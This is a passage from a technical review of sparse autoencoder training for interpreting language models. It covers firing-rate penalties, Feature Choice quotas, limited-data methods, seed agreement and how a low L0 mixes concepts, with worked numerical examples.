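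Under an L0 penalty, an isolated feature is worth keeping on an input if its size there is above √λ. Under the quadratic penalty, the cutoff is √(λ(1 + 2p/p₀)), which rises with the feature's firing rate p. Suppose λ = 0.1 and a signal is present on half of all tokens, with sizes spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| Penalty | Cutoff | Firing rate | Share of the signal's squared size lost |
|---|---|---|---|
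| L0 | 0.32 | 42% | 0.4% |
| Quadratic, p₀ = 0.1 | 0.83 | 29% | 7% |
| Quadratic, p₀ = 0.01 | 1.54 | 11% | 46% |

So the penalty does not cap how often a feature fires. A strong, common signal can keep its feature's firing rate above 10% even with the smaller p₀, although the feature then fails to capture almost half of the signal. The effect of this loss depends on whether other features capture the missing part.

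### Results on Gemma

Smith and colleagues tested the penalty on SAEs with 131,000 features, trained from scratch on instruction data at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They compared the two settings of p₀ with standard JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs.

The quadratic penalty suppressed the high-frequency features and hardly changed the rest of the histogram, particularly with p₀ = 0.1. This is consistent with the penalty table, since with p₀ = 0.01 the marginal penalty is already three times the normal one for a feature that fires on 1% of tokens. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty but still compared favourably with TopK and Gated. Slightly worse reconstruction was to be expected, because training no longer minimises L0 itself.

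Automatic interpretability scores were less conclusive. The plain average over features showed no clear pattern, and the quadratic SAEs scored slightly below some of the others. Averages weighted by firing rate tended to favour the quadratic penalty over the standard one, though Gated SAEs seemed best at low L0. With the quadratic penalty, the weighted score also rose with L0 beyond a certain point, the opposite of the trend for the other methods. The researchers had no good explanation for this and did not pursue it. They also found that some high-frequency features remained with p₀ = 0.01 and were interpretable.

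The researchers were unsure whether the penalty is an improvement overall. They had not tested it extensively on practical tasks such as steering the model or probing for a concept, nor had they combined it with a Matryoshka loss or Anthropic's newer JumpReLU recipe. They also had more basic doubts, since dense features may represent something meaningful and the penalty may only break them into pieces.

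Google DeepMind nevertheless used a version of it in its next public collection of SAEs, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gemma Scope 2*. The collection covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The main sparsity penalty is the squared distance between the number of active features and a target, so it depends on how many features fire, not on which ones. A secondary penalty, which the paper describes in words, targets high-frequency features. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* states that every model in the release was trained with this secondary penalty.

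With an aggressive version of the secondary penalty, McDougall and colleagues found no features that fired on more than 10% of tokens. They measured this on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 51 million tokens, so the result isn't due to a small sample. It is stronger than the result on Gemma 2, where the penalty left some dense features. But a histogram without dense features shows only that the penalty worked as intended, not where the information in those features went.

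### The splitting objection

Splitting a dense feature is one of the easiest ways to lower the quadratic penalty. With p₀ = 0.1, a feature that fires on half of all tokens adds 0.5 × (1 + 5) = 3 to the penalty. If five features with the same decoder direction replace it, each covering a different fifth of those tokens, then each fires on 10% of all tokens and adds 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The total falls by two thirds, from 3 to 1. An L0 penalty does not encourage this split, because L0 and the reconstruction stay the same.

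The five features also can't divide the signal cleanly by its strength. A JumpReLU feature fires on everything above its threshold, so features with parallel encoder rows would all fire on the strongest inputs. To fire on different inputs, they have to respond to something else as well. A feature for "late in the text" might split into features such as "late in a legal text" and "late in a sports report". Each would fire less often than the original, and a reader might find each plausible, but no single feature would represent position any more.

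Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may produce several rarer features that are just as hard to interpret. They suspect the same could be happening in Gated SAEs, which also have few features that fire more than 10% of the time. A reader of their notes argued that if the dense features are a basis for a subspace that the model uses on most tokens, splitting them moves the SAE further from the model, even if interpretability scores improve. One of the researchers replied that something like this was quite plausible and that they were offering the penalty as an idea, not as a better method.

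The objection has since become stronger, because some dense features turned out to have a function in the model. But the differences between random seeds in *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* suggest that the individual dense features are partly arbitrary. If so, replacing them may do little harm, as long as the new features still cover the same subspace. None of the published results on the penalty test this.

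The same reader asked why the spread of firing rates should matter at all. An L0 penalty at least has a rationale, since using fewer features shortens the description of each activation. The example with 1,000 features supports this criticism. If all of them fire on 2% of tokens, an efficient code that treats the features as independent needs about 141 bits per token to record which are active. If 20 fire on 50% of tokens and the rest on 1.02%, the code needs only about 100 bits, because the rarer features are easier to predict. At equal L0 and equal reconstruction, the SAE with dense features therefore gives the shorter description, but the frequency penalty favors the SAE with the longer one.

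The researchers answered that a training method can be ad hoc as long as the evaluation measures what people care about. That is reasonable, but automatic interpretability scores are weak evidence here, as the reader also noted, because a split feature may well be easier to describe than the original. A more direct test would compare SAEs with and without the penalty at the same L0 and count how many features it takes to read off a known dense signal, such as a token's position. If one feature is enough without the penalty and ten are needed with it, the penalty has split the signal.

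### Feature Choice: a quota for each feature

Feature Choice SAEs, which Kola Ayonrinde introduced in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, fix the firing rates directly, a stricter constraint than a penalty. Each feature fires only on the tokens in the batch where its pre-activation is highest, whereas TopK keeps the k strongest features for each token.

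Consider two features and four tokens, with a quota of one token per feature.

| Feature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

TopK with k = 1 would select feature A on every token and leave B dead. Feature Choice keeps A on token 2 and B on token 1, so both fire on a quarter of the tokens and both get a gradient. Tokens 3 and 4 get no features.

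The quotas need not be equal. Equal quotas have some appeal because, if all features are about equally informative, each firing then carries the most information. But in SAEs that Gao and colleagues had released, Ayonrinde found that firing rates roughly followed Zipf's law. He therefore gave the i-th most frequent feature a quota proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(i+\beta)^{\alpha}},$$

with α ≈ 1 and β ≈ 6.8 fitted to SAEs on GPT-2-sized activations. These quotas recovered over 10% more of the language model's loss than equal ones did. This is the best available evidence against a single target rate for every feature, and it counts against the KL penalty as well.

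Zipf quotas require some features to be dense. Ayonrinde's smallest SAEs had 3,072 features, four times the 768 dimensions of the activations. If the 0.8% sparsity he reports is the average firing rate, the quota formula gives the most frequent feature a rate of about 52% and puts 33 features above 10%. With Feature Choice, the person who chooses the quotas decides how many features are dense.

Training starts with Mutual Choice, which is closely analogous to BatchTopK, and an auxiliary loss for "dying" features. These are among the rarest 25% and fire less than 60% as often as the Zipf curve predicts. The loss trains them on the remaining reconstruction error, as AuxK does for dead features, but before they stop firing. Fine-tuning with Feature Choice then needs no auxiliary loss.

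Ayonrinde reports no dead features, even in SAEs with 16 and 34 million features. The paper's experimental setup describes SAEs with up to 24,576 features (32 times the activation width), so it is unclear how he trained the larger ones. Having no dead features also doesn't show that every feature is useful, because any feature with a quota of at least one token has to fire in every batch. A feature that has learned nothing useful will still fire on the tokens that match it best.

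Fixed quotas are especially problematic for rare concepts. In the SAE with 3,072 features, the smallest quota is about two tokens in a batch of 1,536. If a feature detects a concept that occurs on one token in 100,000, about 98% of batches don't contain the concept, but the feature still has to fire about twice in each of them. Ayonrinde notes that batches must be large enough for each feature to be expected to activate every few batches. A quota of one token per batch would match this concept's rate only if each batch had 100,000 tokens.

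### Starting every feature at a chosen rate

A gentler option is to set the firing rates once, before training, and let them change afterwards. This involves computing the dot products of a sample of activations with each feature's row of the untrained encoder, sorting them, and choosing a bias that puts the desired share above the threshold. If the products are normally distributed, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean for a 1% rate and 3.09 for a 0.1% rate.

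Anthropic's 2025 recipe sets its initial biases this way. Giving each feature its own bias also cancels the effect of a constant offset in the activations, so all features initially fire at the same rate even when γ is high.

The correction from fitted biases may not last, because small changes to the encoder weights on a large constant dimension can undo it within a few training steps. Mean-centring removes the offset itself, so fitted biases are useful alongside it but a poor replacement for it. They also affect dense and dead features only indirectly, by changing where training starts.

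A more forceful version keeps adjusting the biases during training. According to a published summary of *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, the method divides the features into groups with target firing rates from 10% down to 0.01%. Training alternates between updating the encoder weights to reduce reconstruction error, with the biases fixed, and adjusting the biases. The method lowers a feature's bias if it has fired more often than its group's target and raises the bias if the feature has hardly fired. Like Zipf quotas, these targets leave room for concepts of very different frequency, but each target is a ceiling, so a feature for a rare concept doesn't have to fire on unrelated inputs to reach it. A ceiling of 10% would still force the SAE to drop any signal present on half of all tokens or split it across several features.

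### How noisy is a rate from one batch?

All of these methods except fitted initial biases repeatedly estimate firing rates, usually from a limited number of tokens. If a feature's true firing rate is p, an estimate from a batch of B independent tokens has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/B). McDougall and colleagues used batches of 4,096.

| True rate | Expected firings in 4,096 tokens | Standard error of the rate | Batches with no firing |
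|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,048 | 0.8 percentage points | none |
| 10% | 410 | 0.5 percentage points | none |
| 0.1% | 4.1 | 0.05 percentage points | 1.7% |
| 0.001% | 0.04 | 0.005 percentage points | 96% |

One batch is therefore enough to identify a dense feature but gives almost no information about a rare one. That is enough for the quadratic penalty, which treats all rare features nearly alike. The KL penalty can't be used on counted rates because it would be infinite for most rare features in most batches. A floor on firing rates is also hard to enforce from one batch. An average over the last thousand batches would contain about 41 firings of a feature with a rate of 0.001%, enough for a rough estimate, but the estimate would lag behind the current rate as the weights change.

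The noise also adds a bias. The square of a noisy estimate is too large on average, by exactly the variance of the estimate:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat p_i^{\,2}\big] = p_i^2 + \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{B}.$$

For a rare feature, dividing the extra term by p₀ gives about pᵢ/(Bp₀), which has the same form as an L0 penalty. With B = 4,096 and p₀ = 0.1, this term raises the effective L0 coefficient by only 0.2%. With B = 256 and p₀ = 0.01, the increase is 39%. Reducing the batch size without adjusting λ would therefore make the SAE sparser for reasons unrelated to dense features.

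These figures assume that the tokens are independent, which is why shuffling matters. Suppose a batch consists of four whole texts of 1,024 tokens each, and a feature for one topic fires throughout 10% of texts. Its estimated rate is zero in 66% of batches and at least 25% in the rest. The average of the squared estimate is more than three times the square of the true rate, so the penalty would be most excessive for features that stay active through a whole text.

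The gradient for the thresholds is also noisy, because it comes only from the few inputs close to each threshold. In the discussion of *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, the developers report that they tried larger batches and momentum to reduce noise, but that these did not particularly help when the number of tokens stayed the same. They used the original L0 penalty, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a penalty on firing rates.

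### Whether these penalties work on limited data

No published experiment appears to have tested a firing-rate penalty while varying the amount of training data. Ayonrinde's runs come closest to training on limited data. He trained each SAE for 10,000 steps or until convergence, and 10,000 steps with batches of 1,536 use about 15 million activations. He did not vary this amount or report whether the features fired at their quotas on new text.

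The quadratic penalty on firing rates may need long runs to have any effect. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that SAEs trained with Google DeepMind's original JumpReLU method need about 2 billion tokens. For roughly the first billion, L0 falls little and raising the sparsity coefficient seems to do nothing. This is one practitioner's experience, and Ghosh and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on as few as 5 million tokens. But the quadratic penalty works through the same thresholds as an L0 penalty, so if the thresholds respond slowly to one, they will probably respond slowly to the other.

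The training schedule can cause the same failure. McDougall and colleagues raise the sparsity coefficient from zero over the first 50,000 steps, or about 205 million activations. With the same settings, a single pass over 10 million tokens would take about 2,440 steps and end with the coefficient at 5% of its intended value. Repeating the data for 100 epochs would complete the schedule, but it would also expose the autoencoder to each example 100 times, giving features more opportunity to memorise individual examples. The quadratic penalty does not prevent this, because a feature that fires on one training token incurs only the ordinary L0 penalty.

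Medical text would be a good setting for testing a firing-rate penalty. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 models with 195,000 clinical questions and answers. These SAEs explained up to 20% more of the variance than SAEs trained on broad text, so the architecture can work on a specialised dataset of this size. Repeating the training with the penalty would show whether it removes dense features there too, and what drawbacks it has.

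The quadratic penalty is also riskier on a narrow corpus, because some of the dense features it penalises will be correct. In a collection of court rulings, a legal feature that fires on 90% of tokens has a penalty of 0.9 × (1 + 9) = 9 with p₀ = 0.1. The SAE could instead learn the opposite feature, which fires on the other 10% and has a penalty of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The dense feature's penalty is 45 times that of its opposite, compared with 9 times under L0. A researcher who adds the quadratic penalty to remove uninterpretable dense features could lose the legal feature first. One way to reduce this risk is to measure the firing rates for the penalty on a broad reference corpus, where the legal feature is rare, and still compute the reconstruction error on the court rulings.

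## Other ways to train on scarce data

A stronger sparsity penalty changes how often features fire, but it adds no information about rare concepts. That information can come from an SAE already trained on general text, or from more text similar to the small dataset. Other methods restrict the SAE so that it is less likely to fit chance patterns in the sample. Researchers developed nearly all of these methods for other purposes, such as detecting harmful requests, and did not vary the amount of training data. The exceptions are a comparison of ways to choose a subset of the data, and measurements of how closely separately trained SAEs agree.

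### Fine-tuning a general SAE

An SAE trained from scratch on clinical notes has to learn features for commas, verbs and plurals as well as diseases. An SAE trained on a much larger set of general text has already learned the common features. Fine-tuning continues its training on the clinical notes, so the SAE only has to learn how they differ from general text.

The main comparison, from Google DeepMind's 2025 research notes, is between training new SAEs only on chat data and fine-tuning existing ones on it. The team had trained its earlier SAEs for the chat version of Gemma on ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts, with no model replies. Smith and colleagues suspected that these SAEs lacked features specific to conversations. They tested whether a classifier built on SAE features could detect harmful requests, including ones disguised in ways the classifier had not seen. Both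 approaches beat the earlier SAEs, and neither was systematically better than the other. The team recommends fine-tuning because it is easier.

The notes don't cover how performance varies with the amount of chat data, so they don't show that fine-tuning needs less of it. Fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to a linear probe, a classifier trained directly on the activations. The probe was nearly perfect with about 4,000 training examples, so someone with that many labelled examples of a single concept may not need an SAE.

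Two variations are relevant to small datasets. In one, the researchers gave some features new random weights before fine-tuning, in case the existing features were too settled to learn anything new. This made no clear difference to detection and removed a slight gain in interpretability scores. In the other, they added the classifier's training prompts to the fine-tuning data and varied how many times the prompts were repeated. Detection on unfamiliar prompts did not change significantly, but the added prompts were only part of a larger mix.

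Fine-tuning requires a general SAE for the same model and layer, and it starts with that SAE's faults, including its dead and dense features. The dead features still get no gradient unless the new text activates them.

### Training on one domain

The alternative is to train all of the SAE's features on the domain. O'Neill and colleagues trained medical SAEs with between 16,384 and about 1 million features on 49 million tokens, roughly one pass over the dataset. These SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance than the Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google DeepMind trained on general text.

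That comparison favours the medical SAEs because only they were trained on medical text. It doesn't show whether fine-tuning Gemma Scope on the same 49 million tokens would have worked as well. The paper also doesn't describe a separate test set, and training used nearly all of the roughly 50 million tokens available. Some of the gain could therefore come from fitting the training text, especially in the largest SAE, which had about 47 training tokens per feature. Training for a single pass reduces this risk, but measuring it would require a held-out set.

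The features became more medical. Some represent infectious mononucleosis or the hair cells of the ear, while the paper's examples from Gemma Scope include features for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". Automatic explanations predict well when features in either group fire, so the difference is in what the features represent.

The drawback is that the training data is narrow. About 94% of the examples come from one collection of medical entrance exam questions, so the SAE may transfer poorly even to hospital notes. A narrow corpus also makes valid features fire more often.

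### Retrieving similar text

A researcher who can't expand a small dataset with more text from the same source can search a larger corpus for similar text. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) call an SAE fine-tuned on such text a Specialized SAE. They started with 9,200 tokens from physics papers and retrieved 13.9 million tokens, about 1,500 times as many, from a public collection of web pages. Fine-tuning took 1,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, or about 4 million tokens, so it did not need to repeat any of the retrieved text.

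On held-out physics papers, the language model predicted text better with this SAE's reconstructions than with those of an SAE fine-tuned on unselected web text, over the same range of L0. Searching for texts by meaning worked better than searching by shared words, which did especially badly when the test text consisted of physics questions in a different format.

Training for several passes over the 9,200 original tokens improved results on physics papers but worsened them on the questions. The researchers suggest that the SAE overfitted to the papers' structure. This is direct evidence that repeating a tiny dataset can make an SAE worse on new text, but the experiment didn't measure whether features became dense.

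The researchers also tested the method on a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses. Removing gender-related features with a general SAE gave 76.0% accuracy on the group the classifier handled worst. Specialized SAEs, fine-tuned on 8 million tokens retrieved from five examples, raised this to 88.5%. Retraining the classifier afterwards almost eliminated the advantage, with accuracy reaching 89.0% for the general SAE and 89.5% for the specialized ones.

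Retrieval works only if the larger corpus contains similar text. Private clinical notes, for example, may have few close matches on the web. If the starting set is unrepresentative, the retrieved text will be too.

When text is plentiful but training is limited, a researcher can train on a varied subset. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with fixed amounts of 5, 25 and 50 million tokens. Picking activations far from those already chosen gave higher auto-interpretability scores than random sampling in 79% of matched comparisons. Random sampling gave better reconstruction, probably because it kept common and rare activations in their usual proportions.

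### Weighting rare cases more heavily

An SAE can have a low average loss while reconstructing rare cases badly. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a tilted loss, which gives more weight to the worst examples in each batch:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{1}{t}\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t\mathcal{L}_i}\right).$$

Here ℒᵢ is the ordinary loss on example i, N is the batch size and t is the tilt. Near t = 0 the formula gives the average loss, and as t grows it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Suppose three examples have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 5. An ordinary average gives each example a quarter of the weight in the gradient, while t = 1 gives the fourth example 95%.

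With a higher tilt, more features represented rare words from physics papers, and automatic explanations of them were more accurate. The features also fired more broadly, which Muhamed and colleagues regard as better coverage but which is a drawback for anyone trying to avoid dense features. A separate test on children's stories can't show whether tilting makes sparse features dense, because the SAE had only 64 features and an L0 of 16, so the average feature fired on 25% of tokens with or without the tilt.

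A large tilt can also slow training and make it numerically unstable. Another risk, on a small, repeated dataset, is that the same few outliers would dominate their batches in every epoch. The published tests don't cover this.

### Adding noise to the inputs

Training an autoencoder to reconstruct clean inputs from copies with random noise added can make it sparse without a sparsity penalty. An active feature passes its share of the noise into the reconstruction, while a feature whose pre-activation is well below zero blocks it. If the noise changes a feature's pre-activation by a standard deviation of 1, it switches the feature on half the time when the clean value is 0, 16% of the time at −1, and only about 0.1% of the time at −3. The loss is therefore lower if most features' pre-activations stay far below zero and jump well above it when the features are needed.

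Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, trained a ReLU autoencoder with 10,000 hidden units for 800 epochs on a vision model's activations for 50,000 images, only five images per hidden unit. Training with more noise made fewer units active on each image, and no units were dead.

This is encouraging for small datasets, because no units died even though the images were few and repeated. But the researchers wanted to explain why brain activity is sparse, and they did not vary the number of images or apply the method to an SAE on a language model. More noise also made reconstructions worse and would probably hide weak concepts first.

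Adding noise to activations may do little to prevent memorisation. In the earlier example with 512 dimensions, a feature aligned with one activation had a cosine similarity of 1 with it and about 0.23 with the closest of 10 million others. If noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the activation's length is added to every dimension, the noise vector is more than twice as long as the activation, but its standard deviation along the feature's direction is still only 10% of the activation's length. The gap between the memorised activation and the closest other activation is almost eight standard deviations, so the feature can still distinguish the memorised one.

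### Weight decay and smaller dictionaries

Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights, λ_w(‖W_e‖² + ‖W_d‖²). If training fixes every decoder direction at length 1, ‖W_d‖² is constant and the penalty shrinks only the encoder. Each step pulls a feature's encoder row towards zero, and only tokens on which the feature fires can produce a gradient that counteracts this. Weight decay should therefore remove features that rarely fire, including both features that memorised one example and valid features for rare concepts.

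Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tested whether weight decay helps TopK SAEs trained with different random seeds learn the same features. With weight decay, the share of live features shared across runs rose from under 2% to about 35% in SAEs for the small language model Pythia-70M.

However, about 90% of the features collapsed with weight decay, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 at k = 40. The number of shared features therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller gain than the percentages suggest. Researchers can also steer a model by adding a feature's direction to its activations to change what it writes. Weight decay raised the success rate of steering from 6.3% to 13.0%, but this counts only features for which a language model could write a valid explanation. With weight decay, 115 of 300 sampled features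 had no valid explanation, compared with none when it wasn't used.

Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from having fewer features, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 would learn much the same features. They did not test this, but the comparison would be useful for scarce data because a smaller dictionary is the simplest way to avoid having more features than the data can support.

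A smaller dictionary also needs a lower k, or its features become denser. At k = 320, cutting the dictionary from 16,384 features to 1,699 would raise the average firing rate from 2% to 19%.

A small dictionary also needs suitable training text. In the test with professors and nurses, Muhamed and colleagues kept only 4,096 of the general SAE's 32,768 features, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 76.0% to 48.6%. Fine-tuning the small SAE on the retrieved text raised that accuracy to 78.8%, slightly above the full general SAE's. They did not vary the amount of retrieved text.

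### Training several SAEs to match

If separately trained SAEs learn the same feature, it is less likely to be an accident of one run. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, turned this idea into a training penalty. They train several SAEs at once and add

$$\alpha\,\big(1 - \overline{m}\big)$$

to the loss, where α sets the strength. To compute m̄, they find each feature's highest cosine similarity with any feature in another SAE, then average over features and over pairs of SAEs. If the average is 0.6 and α is 3, the penalty is 1.2. The method also restarts an SAE with new random weights if too many of its features are inactive early in training.

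The researchers trained five SAEs on GPT-2 Small with only 2 million tokens, an amount they did not vary. The effect on reconstruction error depended on k. At k = 6, the error fell by 17.5%, from 0.00160 to 0.00132, though the paper reports 21% because it divides by the lower figure. At k = 30, the error rose by 8.6%.

Replacing GPT-2's activations with the reconstructions gave a prediction loss of 10.1 with the penalty at k = 6 and 10.8 without it. GPT-2's normal loss on this text was 3.1, and choosing uniformly among its 50,257 tokens would give 10.8. So even the better SAE lost most of the information GPT-2 needed, and this result is weak evidence that matching improves a useful SAE.

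The method multiplies training compute by the number of SAEs. It also makes agreement between the SAEs useless as independent evidence, because the penalty trains them to agree.

### Agreement across random seeds as a check

Without such a penalty, agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds helps to show which features the data determine. If the data strongly favour a feature, training should find it from any random starting weights. Researchers check for agreement by matching features across SAEs trained on the same data, often with the rule that Ghosh and colleagues used to compare SAEs trained on different amounts of data.

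On artificial data with 512 known concepts, Marks and colleagues found a correlation of 0.625 between a feature's similarity to its partner in another SAE and its similarity to a true concept. Agreement between SAEs is therefore informative but far from conclusive evidence that a feature matches a true concept. In some runs, about 15 features per SAE matched across SAEs without matching any true concept. These features rarely fired, so checking firing rates as well would help identify them.

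Measured agreement varies enormously:

| SAEs | Features that agree across seeds |
|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features | 30% |
| *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), k = 64 | about 64% |
| The same study, k = 128 | about 56% |
| The same study, k = 256 | near zero |
| Jedryszek and Crook, TopK without weight decay | under 2% |
| Jedryszek and Crook, TopK with weight decay | about 35% of live features |

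The studies used different models and training settings, so the figures are best compared within a study. Paulo and Belrose also found that L1 SAEs agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, even at the same level of sparsity.

The *Neighbor Crowding* study varied the number of training tokens, and the table shows its results for the largest number, 1 billion. At k = 64 and k = 128, agreement followed an S-shaped curve as the number of tokens grew, but at k = 256 it stayed near zero. Disagreement can therefore come from too little training data or from a loose limit on active features, and more data did not fix the second problem.

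A theorem by Ghosh and colleagues helps explain this. They prove that an SAE trained on a sample and one trained on the full data converge to the same features as both datasets grow, if several conditions hold. One is that the training objective has a single best set of features, apart from their order. If several sets are equally good, more data won't necessarily make the two SAEs agree.

The check can mislead if the SAEs start from the same weights, as those of Ghosh and colleagues apparently did. Matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK features learned from 5 million tokens, although only 2% were similar enough to count as shared. In one pair of L1 features with the same index, one responded to the word "average" and the other to mathematical formatting, so features can remain partners without learning the same thing. SAEs fine-tuned from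 one general SAE also share starting weights, so they could agree on almost all their features even if the small dataset determined very little of what they learned.

Agreement across seeds also can't rule out memorisation, because two SAEs trained on the same unusual example may both learn a feature for it. Training each SAE on a different half of the documents would be a stricter test, but each would have only half of an already small dataset.

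*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. Dropping the unstable features should therefore do little harm on average, but it could remove the rare concepts for which someone collected a specialised dataset.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* tests for stable features using a single SAE, which takes less compute than training several. Six statistics from that SAE predicted which features would be stable with an AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for firing rate alone, so a histogram of firing rates is a poor guide to stability. The SAEs were trained on 1 billion tokens, and anyone with a much smaller dataset would need to check the predictions by training at least one more SAE with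 a different seed.

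## Whether sparser features are more monosemantic

Researchers limit how often features fire partly because they expect sparser features to be more monosemantic. "Sparser" can describe a single feature with a low firing rate or a whole SAE with a low L0. The evidence only partly supports this expectation, and in some experiments a lower L0 made features less monosemantic.

### Three separate claims

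The expectation that sparser features are more monosemantic combines three claims about a feature that rarely fires: that it is easier to explain, that it responds to only one concept, and that the network uses that concept. None of these follows from a low firing rate. A feature can be easier to explain but still respond to more than one concept, or it can respond to only one concept that the network doesn't use.

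Features in the ultralow-density cluster fire very rarely, and almost nobody can explain them. A feature for the token "die" is easy to explain, because "fires on the token 'die'" predicts its activations perfectly. But the feature is not monosemantic, because it responds to both the English word for death and the German article. Bricken and colleagues also trained an SAE on a transformer with randomly shuffled weights and found features that each fired on only one token, such as "file" or "nature". Each of these features responds to one thing, but the shuffled network has learned nothing that could use it.

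The same study supports the first claim. An annotator scored 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The median was 12 for the features and 0 for the neurons. The features fire far less often than the neurons, which were active on nearly half of randomly sampled tokens. But the features also point in different directions from the neurons, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from firing less often.

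### How too low an L0 mixes concepts

Suppose concepts A and B lie at right angles, each with strength 1 and each present on 40% of inputs. L0 is so low that the SAE can use a feature for B but none for A. It can still reduce the error along A by putting a constant amount of A in its decoder bias and a further amount in B's feature. The error is smallest when the reconstruction contains the average amount of A, both when B is present and when it is absent. B's feature should therefore contain

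$$P(A \mid B) - P(A \mid \text{not } B)$$

units of A.

| How A and B are related | A's rate with B | A's rate without B | A in B's feature | Error along A, pure feature | Error along A, mixed feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tend to occur together | 70% | 20% | +0.5 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| independent | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| tend to exclude each other | 10% | 60% | −0.5 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

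B's feature fires equally often in all these cases, so the mixed version has a lower error at the same L0.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this pattern in trained SAEs. They generated artificial activations from five perpendicular concepts, each present on 40% of inputs, so an average input contained two. The first concept tended to occur with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five concepts exactly. At an L0 of 1.8, the features for the other four concepts each gained a positive component of the first concept, but no component of one another. Making the correlations negative made these components negative too.

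The SAE with an L0 of 1.8 started from the correct solution and training moved it away, so unlucky starting weights can't explain the result. Negative components may be the bigger problem in language, where most pairs of specific topics exclude each other. The paper's example is a French poetry feature with a meaningless negative component for Harry Potter.

A larger test used 50 concepts, with 11 present on an average input. At an L0 of 5, every feature mixed several concepts, and the features for common concepts were the worst affected. At an L0 of 18, some features were mixed but many were correct. An SAE built from the true directions and limited to an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong features. Comparisons at equal L0 can therefore favour the wrong SAE.

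Starting with too low an L0 also caused errors that persisted after L0 was corrected. Many features stayed wrong when the researchers raised L0 from 2 to the correct value of 11 during training, whereas the SAE still learned the right features when they lowered it from 20 to 11.

### Looking for a suitable L0

Nobody knows how many concepts are present on an average token in a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the SAE's decoder. A pure feature's direction should have almost no overlap with an input that lacks its concept. In the example above, ignoring the bias, an input containing only A has an overlap of 0 with a pure B feature and about 0.45 with the feature that has 0.5 units of A mixed in.

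Their measure takes a batch of b inputs, computes the overlap (x − b_d) · dᵢ for every input and every feature, and returns the (n × b)-th largest value. The number n has to be well above any plausible L0, so that this value comes from features that should be inactive. Setting n to about half the number of features worked best on language models. A lower result suggests less mixing. On the artificial data with 50 concepts, the measure was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

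The researchers then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features on 500 million tokens, using one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The measure rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Performance on sparse probing, which tests whether a few features can identify a labelled concept, peaked near the same L0. For SAEs trained on another layer of Gemma with 1 billion tokens, the best L0 was between 200 and 250. Most public SAEs whose L0 the researchers could look up had an L0 below 100, and the researchers conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0.

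Two different measures agree, which makes this more convincing, but neither shows that the features at an L0 of 200 are the concepts the model uses. The measure is also less reliable at high L0. For one Gemma layer, it stayed nearly flat above 200, and its lowest point was somewhere in that flat region. At an L0 of 750, some features seemed purer than at 200 and others more mixed, so a single L0 may not suit every feature. Finding the best L0 requires training a series of SAEs. An automatic search worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

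A suitable L0 also depends on the text and the size of the SAE. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAEs a quarter as many features as there were concepts. Most of the SAEs did well at an L0 of about 25, although the average input contained 34 concepts. An L0 of 200 from web text is therefore a poor default for a small SAE trained on clinical notes. With 1,024 features, the average feature would fire on almost 20% of tokens.

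SynthSAEBench also matched each feature to the closest true concept and compared when the two were active. At lower L0, when a feature fired, its concept was more likely to be present (higher precision), but the feature missed more of the inputs that contained the concept (lower recall). A low L0 can therefore make a feature's activations look more monosemantic while mixing other concepts into its decoder direction. Someone who read only the passages on which the feature fires would not notice the mixing.

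### Feature splitting

Rare features can also result from splitting. In larger SAEs, several narrower features often replace a broad one. Bricken and colleagues tracked this for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. Their SAE with 512 features had one base64 feature, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

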